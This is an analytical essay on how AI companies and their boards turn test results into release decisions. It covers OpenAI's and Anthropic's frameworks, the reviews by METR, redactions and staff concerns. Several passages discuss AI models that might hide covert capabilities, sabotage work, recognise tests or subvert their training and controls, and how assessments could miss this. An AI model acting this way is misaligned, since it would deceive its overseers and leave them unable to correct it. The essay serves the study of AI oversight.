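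The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing on the directors' behalf. Boeing also agreed to add a director with relevant safety expertise and to create an ombudsperson program for employees' concerns. The directors did not admit wrongdoing.

### The limits of the duty

The courts let both cases continue without deciding what had happened. At that stage, judges assume the shareholders' factual claims are true and draw reasonable inferences in their favor. Neither case went to trial, where evidence could have shown whether the directors had heard more than the minutes recorded.

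Shareholders must also show that directors acted in bad faith, which is much harder than showing they did a poor job. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company, brought after hackers used its product to attack its customers. Shareholders alleged that the full board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. But the board had assigned the subject to committees, and the court found that weak reporting between a committee and the board did not amount to bad faith.

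A board can respond to these rulings by creating a safety committee, putting safety on the agenda every quarter and recording the discussion. These steps would have corrected the most obvious faults at Blue Bell and Boeing. However, the rulings do not specify how accurate, clear or recent the reports must be. A board that discussed a one-word "green" rating every quarter might well meet the duty, although the same report would fall far short of BCBS 239. Bank supervisors can demand the figures behind a rating at any time, while a Delaware court examines them only if shareholders sue, usually after the harm has occurred.

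## How AI companies turn evaluation results into release recommendations

AI companies have no equivalent of the banks' BCBS 239, so they have mostly written their own procedures for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). These documents, usually called safety frameworks, describe how a company judges its test results and, in some cases, who makes the final decision. Laws in California and Europe now rely on them.

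### Five steps from scores to a decision

Most of the procedures involve roughly the same five steps, and at each one somebody replaces a body of evidence with a shorter statement. The table follows OpenAI's process, in which an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders. The statements in the third column are illustrations:

| Step | Evidence going in | Statement coming out | Who is responsible |
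|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Scores from many tests, with doubts about each | "The model has reached the High level" | Staff write a Capabilities Report, and the advisory group judges it |
| Safeguards | Attempts to get past filters, monitoring and security | "The safeguards are sufficient" | Staff write a Safeguards Report, and the advisory group judges it |
| Residual risk | Both judgments, and the likelihood and scale of harm | "The remaining risk is acceptable" | The advisory group |
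| Recommendation | The residual risk and the possible next steps | "Release" | The advisory group |
| Decision | The recommendation, and anything else the leaders consider | Yes or no | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains the first step in some detail. Before a release, staff run a suite of tests, each with a preset threshold score that suggests the model may have reached a higher risk tier. Scoring below the threshold can help rule that out, but reaching it doesn't prove the model is in the higher tier, so staff also consider slower evidence, such as attacks by human experts and tests by outside organizations. The verdict is a "holistic judgment" of all this evidence, so a director can't infer it from the scores alone.

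Each tier also covers a wide range of capability. For cyberattacks, a Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks that stop small groups from attacking on a larger scale. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Two models could both be in Tier 2 even though one is barely above Tier 1 and the other is nearly in Tier 3. Two risks in the same cell of a risk matrix can differ in the same way if they sit at opposite corners.

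OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later get more out of it with better tools. It has also counted models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. By that rule, the invented company whose model succeeded in 6 of 40 trials would count the model as over the 20% limit, because the 95% interval for its success rate includes 20%.

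When tests are small, a company following the rule will often treat a model as over the limit when its true success rate is below it. With 40 trials, a model with a true success rate of 10% would count as over the limit about 58% of the time. With 250 trials, this would happen less than 1% of the time. The rule therefore gives companies a good reason to pay for larger tests.

A low score can also mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one (Anthropic, 2026). It had disclosed this in its internal Capability Report and thought it was unlikely to have greatly underestimated the model. But someone who saw only the verdict would not have known that the techniques were missing.

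Evidence about safeguards is often thinner than evidence about capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no framework that proved its safeguards against misuse would be strong enough, and the best ones scored 25% on this point. OpenAI's framework listed possible ways to test its safeguards but did not commit to using any of these tests.

At the third step, OpenAI requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate it. For example, a team might write that the risk is acceptable as long as only approved customers can use the model. This is a good requirement because it prompts writers to include doubts that people tend to leave out when they retell a finding. It would help directors only if the version they read still included the conditions.

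### Advice and decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the Safety Advisory Group as a group of company leaders from different functions. The group reads the two staff reports, assesses the residual risk and advises leadership on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy" (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Leadership can reject the advice or decide without the group.

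Separating advice from decision gives the board a recommendation to compare with the decision if leaders overrule the group. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the vice president who had presented the engineers' advice against launching helped to reverse it. The weakness of the separation is that the advisers work for the people they advise. OpenAI did not name the advisers when it updated the framework in April 2025, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

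According to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, its board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 that oversees major releases. The committee can demand reports and reverse a decision. Few other companies give directors so much formal power. However, the committee can use that power only if it knows there is something to ask about. OpenAI promises it "visibility into processes," which does not guarantee that it will see every recommendation before the release.

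In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work to add stricter safeguards, according to *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026). *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for models at the Critical level during development, whatever the plans for release.

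Later that month, a dispute began over who does the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers both accounts and notes that they describe the same arrangement, in which separate senior people lead the work on different risks, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

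Jain and the Safety Advisory Group can still see everything, even if Constantin's original article was right to conclude that no single team now sees the whole picture. This arrangement makes their work more important because they may be the first people to consider the risks together. For example, five specialists could each truthfully report a 0.9% yearly chance of disaster, within a limit of 1% per area, but the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 4.4% if the risks were independent.

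*OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. This raises a different concern, because that executive would be responsible both for producing new models and for the people who might advise against releasing them.

### Anthropic's move from thresholds to risk reports

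Anthropic has issued eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, four of them between February and May 2026. Version 3.0 replaced a rule about thresholds with a broader judgment about risk. Version 3.3 took effect on May 26, 2026.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed two outcomes. Either the model was far enough below the thresholds, or it had crossed one and Anthropic had the required safeguards in place. Anthropic also implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable, although an escape clause let it relax its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

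Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if it alone paused, less careful companies could take the lead. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The project manager in the illustration of Crawford and Sobel's model had a similar incentive.

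Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and explains why the company is continuing. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight numbered claims to support its overall assessment of the risk from misaligned models. A director who doubts the conclusion can ask which claim is weakest, which is harder with a one-word rating. But a company can release several models in six months, so the latest report may not fully cover the newest one. System cards, which describe the tests on a particular model, partly fill this gap. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also refined the rules for updates between reports.

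The Responsible Scaling Officer still oversees compliance with the policy. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, and since early 2026 they can also make informal inquiries before deciding whether to report. Under the version of the policy that the framework study scored, complaints about the officer's conduct went to the board rather than to the officer.

The board does not have to approve every release, but under version 3.0, it and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on "marginal" risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic adds to what other companies' models already create. Requiring approval here is sensible because small additions accumulate. If rivals' models already create a 2% yearly chance of a disaster and each new release adds 0.2 percentage points, ten releases would double the risk.

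However, management writes the report, so it can presumably avoid the vote by arguing that the total risk is low rather than that the added risk is small. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval for any model above a certain capability level, which would be harder to avoid.

The Trust is better placed than most boards to question management. In announcing the economist Ben Bernanke's appointment to the Trust in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of managers and investors and said they own no shares in the company. Version 3.2 of the policy required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. It also gave the trustees the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The option of an outside review makes the briefings more useful, because trustees who doubt what they hear can have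 someone else check it.

Outside review is otherwise required only in narrow cases. Under version 3.0, a third party must review the report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the published report significantly redacted. The bar for "highly capable" is very high. Another third party checks every year whether the company followed its main procedures, but a company could pass that check even if its report was wrong, as long as it was on time and properly approved.

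Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow in practice. They seem right about honesty, but the old promise also let directors simply ask before a release whether the required safeguards were in place. Under the new policy, directors have to judge an argument, which takes more time and knowledge.

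### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's framework is unclear about who could stop a release. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review a model. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function." The company may have clear internal rules, but outsiders can't tell which group would have to agree to a release, or whether it could overrule an executive who wanted to go ahead.

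The same revision made one threshold less precise. The older threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave an example that testers could compare results with, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The newer one refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates, so testers would have to decide for themselves what that means. Version 3.0 also lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. Anthropic requires approval from its board and Trust for the same argument.

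Meta's framework sets out clear steps for deciding whether to release a model and mentions a leadership team that takes part. But a model crosses Meta's threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already enable the same catastrophe, Meta's model would not cross the threshold, however dangerous both were.

Microsoft makes designated senior executives responsible for risks and commits to retesting models at least every six months. Its framework is also subject to independent internal audit, although it isn't clear whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only whether staff had followed the procedure.

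### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, is the most detailed comparison of these frameworks. It scores 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

If one company adopted the best commitment that anyone had made on each criterion, it would score 54%. The gap between current practice and this ceiling was widest for governance, which covers who decides, who advises and who checks. The median there was 20% and the ceiling 75%. Companies could therefore improve most quickly by copying one another, without waiting for new research on testing. These are some of the governance scores for the five companies discussed above:

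| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% | 15% | 25% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| People who challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 25% | 10% or less |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
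| Outside audit or review | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Another criterion was reporting risk data to senior management and the board. OpenAI matched Anthropic's 75%, G42 and Amazon scored 50%, Naver scored 10%, and xAI and Cohere scored zero. OpenAI earned its score for reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group, a group of staff. Amazon promised to tell senior leaders about any test result over a critical threshold, so a result just under the threshold, such as the invented company's 15%, might never reach them. G42, an Emirati company, promised to give its executives detailed results at least every six months, whatever they showed. Although G42 scored lower than OpenAI, its promise would be more likely to bring a near miss to executives' attention.

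The scores measure companies' public commitments rather than their conduct. The researchers used their own judgment to score whether each commitment existed, but did not score its quality. Anthropic's scores predate version 3.0. Still, a director can use the criteria as a checklist. Someone at Google DeepMind or Meta could ask which board committee reviews catastrophic risk, and it would be a cause for concern if nobody knew.

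### Reporting duties in law and in the White House Accord

Governments have started to require some of this reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary.

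| Rule | Main reporting duties | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework, and a report on each new frontier model. Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. Report critical incidents within 15 days | Companies must describe any they use |
| RAISE Act | Publish a framework. Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
| EU code | Give the EU's AI Office a framework, and a report on each model with the reasons for accepting its risks | Usually required, with exceptions |

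*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the Accord as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators who work inside the company. What such evaluators catch will depend largely on what they examine. One who checks only whether the company held the right meetings would not notice that a summary left out the number of trials.

The EU code requires the most useful explanation, in which a company justifies accepting the risk, identifies conditions that would undermine the justification, and describes how it made the decision. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Its Irish subsidiary's board oversees these risks for EU purposes. The committee that can reverse a release belongs to a different board, so each board needs to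 know what the other has heard.

SB 53 comes closest to requiring companies to send bad news to the board. Large AI developers must let staff report serious dangers anonymously and share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A warning could therefore reach the board even if the executive responsible for a release didn't pass it on. But none of the rules in the table requires a board vote on a release or a check that directors understood what they read.

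SB 53 also gives AI companies an incentive to keep their commitments vague. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to "pause if the success rate reaches 20%." The fine is small for companies of this size, but their lawyers may still prefer the vaguer wording.

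### Fixed thresholds and overall judgments

A fixed threshold is easy to use because people choose it before they know the result. A director doesn't have to understand cyberattacks to ask whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the company then did what it had promised. Exceptions are also harder to argue for once everyone has agreed on the rule.

Those advantages shrink when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." The company sensibly published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. But the verdict, "not crossed," sounds as definite as it would for a much weaker model.

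Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with one based on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. This is also hard to measure, because much of the evidence arrives after the progress has happened. Anthropic can therefore count the threshold as met if it expects the doubling.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic statements from November 2026 that appear to conflict. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said the model did not seem to meet the threshold. In a stock market filing dated one day later, it said the threshold had been met. Both can be true, because the first statement was about one model and the second was about future models and the overall rate of progress. But a director who read only one of them would be misled.

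If a model meets the threshold, Anthropic's current policy commits the company to pursuing the relevant safety goals in its published roadmap, but the company will not necessarily stop. A model can also cross a threshold without posing a high danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

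An overall judgment can account for this because it considers the safeguards and the likely harm as well as the capability. It can also combine risks that look small individually. But a company can adjust an overall judgment to fit the decision it wants to make. Every company in the framework study scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable," so a company could later accept a risk it had judged too high without changing its policy.

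The two approaches work better together. A threshold can determine when the board must receive a full report, and the report can estimate the total risk and compare it with a limit the board set beforehand. The threshold should be low enough to catch near misses, since crossing it would lead to a meeting instead of a pause, which would also give staff less reason to argue that a model falls just below it.

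A board should be especially careful when a company changes a threshold that its models are close to crossing. In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office got back under its value-at-risk (VaR) limit by changing the model it used to calculate VaR. Anthropic explained its threshold change publicly and at length, and its reasons were unrelated to any one model's score. Even so, directors should see the latest results judged against both the old threshold and the new one.

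## Published AI risk reports, outside reviews and staff accounts

Outsiders can't see an AI company's board papers, but they can read the risk reports that some companies publish. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic released a 186-page Risk Report covering its models as of July 15. More than 50 pages are about misalignment, which roughly means a model acting in ways that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low." In February, it rated a similar risk "very low but not negligible."

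A director comparing the two ratings would conclude, probably correctly, that the risk had risen, but the ratings cover slightly different dangers. The February rating was for "sabotage," in which Anthropic included harm from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August rating is higher but covers a narrower danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code.

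In February, Anthropic also used "low" in two senses. The summary table listed one risk as "very low," two as "very low but not negligible," and one as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty." The sentence below the table described all four as "low." Someone who read only that sentence in February and only the word "low" in August would not have noticed any change.

### From eight claims to one word

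Anthropic supports the August rating with eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks the company relies on. Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that would show up only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). It breaks down the risk from each kind in the same way:

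risk = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The claims fill in most of this formula with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No claim | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, context-dependent | No separate claim | "Low" | "Likely" |

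None of the eight claims contains a number, so readers have to supply their own. For pervasive misalignment, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards would prevent 70% of the harm. Multiplying 1% by the remaining 30% gives 0.3%. Another reader might choose 10% and 55%, which gives 4.5%, or 15 times as much. Both would also have to guess how severe the harm would be.

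The rating of "very unlikely" combines four weaker arguments. Anthropic judges pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained these models, and "unlikely" given its tests of their behavior. Together, these judgments can justify "very unlikely" only if they rest on separate evidence.

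Suppose a reader starts at 50% and takes "unlikely" to mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 35%. Together, the four arguments lower the chance to about 2% if they are independent, but only to about 20% if they all rest on the same evidence.

The four arguments are not fully independent, because several of them assume that staff would have noticed the misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. If the reader thinks there is a 20% chance of that, and would give the four arguments no weight in that case, the 2% rises to more than 11%. The first claim therefore matters more than the other seven, and a director with time for only one question should probably ask about it.

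Mowshowitz read the claims one by one and objects most strongly to the claim about preventing harm from pervasive misalignment. He argues that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to notice it, and a company is unlikely to prevent harm from something it hasn't noticed. This is also a good objection to the formula, because safeguards are least likely to work when the misalignment exists, so an estimate of how well they work in general would be too optimistic. Mowshowitz still accepts "low" as the overall rating.

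At the last step, Anthropic judged that its claims implied a "very low" risk, then chose "low" because it had become less certain. This was cautious, but it combined the size of the risk and the company's confidence in its estimate into one word. A director who sees only "low" can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or the company became less sure about them. The February rating for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty," stated the two separately.

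### What a reader of the summary might miss

On pages 67 and 68, Anthropic lists four ways its assessment could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the company builds larger models. They might recognize tests more often than the company believes. Context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

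These limitations come more than 50 pages after the executive summary. The February summary table had rows for the threat, the models, their capabilities, the safeguards, future plans and the rating, but none for limitations. Doubt appeared mainly in a few words in the ratings and a note that one threat was "inherently uncertain." A row headed "What would make this rating wrong" would have taken little space.

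Short descriptions can also hide how much the evidence varies. The August report covers Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally and calls a "noticeable improvement" for many tasks. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index of general capability, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest released model the report covers. A director worried about AI speeding up AI research would want to see the scores on that test.

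A one-word rating can also draw attention away from the rest of a document. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* criticizes most news coverage for leading with the change to "low." Section 4 disclosed that, for 11 months, the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations, which the article considers more serious. A board that discussed only the ratings would not have discussed this disclosure.

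Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this report. Mowshowitz was skeptical of risk reports at first but changed his mind because the company disclosed mistakes it could have kept private. Anthropic also printed a review of the assessment, written by its own AI, Claude. The review includes a criticism that Mowshowitz also makes, that behavioral tests may be unreliable when Anthropic knows what they measure and might train its models to do well on them. A model reviewing a report about itself is hardly independent, but companies could likewise print criticism beside the argument in their board papers.

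### What METR agreed with

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. The first was a 2025 pilot in which Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from two older models "very low but not negligible," according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic used the same words in February 2026 for a much more capable model. METR's three reviews from 2026 all agreed with Anthropic's rating and objected to something else:

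| Review | What METR could use | Rating it agreed with | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, on automated research in the February report | The report and some private material | "Very low" | The evidence in the report did not support the rating |
| October 20, on misalignment in the August report | The internal version of the report | "Low" | The methodology |
| November 5, on automated research in the August report | The private version, internal data and staff interviews | "Low" | The models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

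The May review is the clearest example of how much is lost when a review is summarized as "agreed." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

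METR found the argument inadequate but agreed, for other reasons, that the risk was very low. A board paper could truthfully state that "METR agrees the risk is very low," but directors would then think METR had found the argument sound. When Anthropic prepared a corrected report, METR avoided a similar problem with its own work by publishing both its original review and an updated one, and advising people to read the original.

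METR called its October review "relatively lightweight." Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check the company's reasoning but not whether it had left out contrary evidence. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the result as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

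### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The November review came from a much deeper investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Their time equaled that of about two and a half people working full time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

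METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." A doubling matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two.

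Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." A factor of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of two, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. The same problem occurs in the invented example, where "below threshold" replaced a result of 15%.

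Anthropic can fairly reply that it expected the true figure to be lower. But readers of the public version did not learn that the estimate was close to two, or that the company thought it might be too high or too low.

METR's own estimate is very uncertain. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

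METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. A director who heard only "twice as fast" would not know how uncertain the estimate was. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is plausible for a report on how to speed up AI research, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But the redactions are a contractual form of uncertainty absorption, since readers have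 to take those conclusions largely on trust.

METR partly made up for the redactions by printing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Companies could include a similar table when they shorten a technical report for directors.

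Giving reviewers more access seems to lead to more redactions. The October reviewers had seen little beyond the report itself, and Anthropic removed nothing from their review. Redactions also mattered little in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A review with no redactions is therefore not necessarily the most informative.

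### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access that employees have. The arrangements they announced that fall differ considerably:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15 | November 16 |
| Evaluators | Six people from METR, plus work with SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
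| Access | "Employee-like," with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Limited to an agreed scope for each pilot |
| Publication | No veto over conclusions, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Public reports, after time for OpenAI to fix problems |
| Openness about limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depend on them | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

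Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, Anthropic wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It also wants them to own no shares in the company they evaluate.

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the new terms remove the veto Anthropic held over the October review. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The November assessment showed that such redactions can remove most of the best evidence even when the conclusions survive.

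Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI set out what it wanted from assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. Allowing this time is common in computer security, where publishing a flaw too early helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding about a poor decision or a misleading summary, which a company can't patch.

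The pilots at OpenAI are narrower but more specific. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behavior. This review could be especially useful to a board, because directors cannot judge for themselves whether a test measures what its name suggests.

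OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes procedures for resolving disputes, talking to employees and disclosing conflicts of interest. Critics say the program falls well short of the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

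An evaluator with a fixed scope can answer the question the company agreed to. With an employee's access, the evaluator may also come across a problem nobody had thought to ask about, such as a private estimate that is less certain than the public one.

### Short verdicts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reduce their test results to a few standard phrases. OpenAI slowed Astra in August because it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber abilities, but by September 1 it said the model had reached that threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) adds that OpenAI planned to release the model widely but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

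"Reached" could mean that testers had now seen the model do something critical, or that they still couldn't rule this out, since OpenAI has counted models as over a threshold in such cases. A director would want to know which, because the first would be a discovery about the model and the second would be a limit of the tests.

Google DeepMind has reported results against two thresholds. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company stated that the model had not reached the critical level for cyberattacks but had passed an "alert threshold" set below that level. Readers can see from this that the model came close, which they could not learn from "not reached" alone. They still can't tell how close it came or how many trials the finding is based on.

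In August, Anthropic's public position was that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That condition is easy to omit when retelling, and a director who remembers only that no pause was necessary would have no reason to ask whether staff were following the safeguards.

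### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

Accounts from inside AI companies sometimes contradict the official version. Helen Toner was a director of OpenAI when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and she left the board. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes were working.

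OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that a law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for the dismissal. That finding doesn't settle whether the old board was misinformed, because it could have received inaccurate information about safety and still dismissed Altman for other reasons. If Toner is right that the board was misinformed, clearer charts or more precise ratings would not have solved the problem.

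The second dispute concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Employees told the Washington Post that the company squeezed its safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. A board paper stating that "testing is complete" would be consistent with both accounts, which is one reason the paper should also say how many days the testers had and what they would have done with more time.

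### What staff said in 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Several employees of leading AI companies felt that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. Others with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

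Better reports might help executives who don't understand the danger, but not those who understand it and choose profits. An independent board that received the same findings might restrain the second group.

Other insiders have described executives as more worried than they sound in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers use measured language with the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) quotes another insider as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

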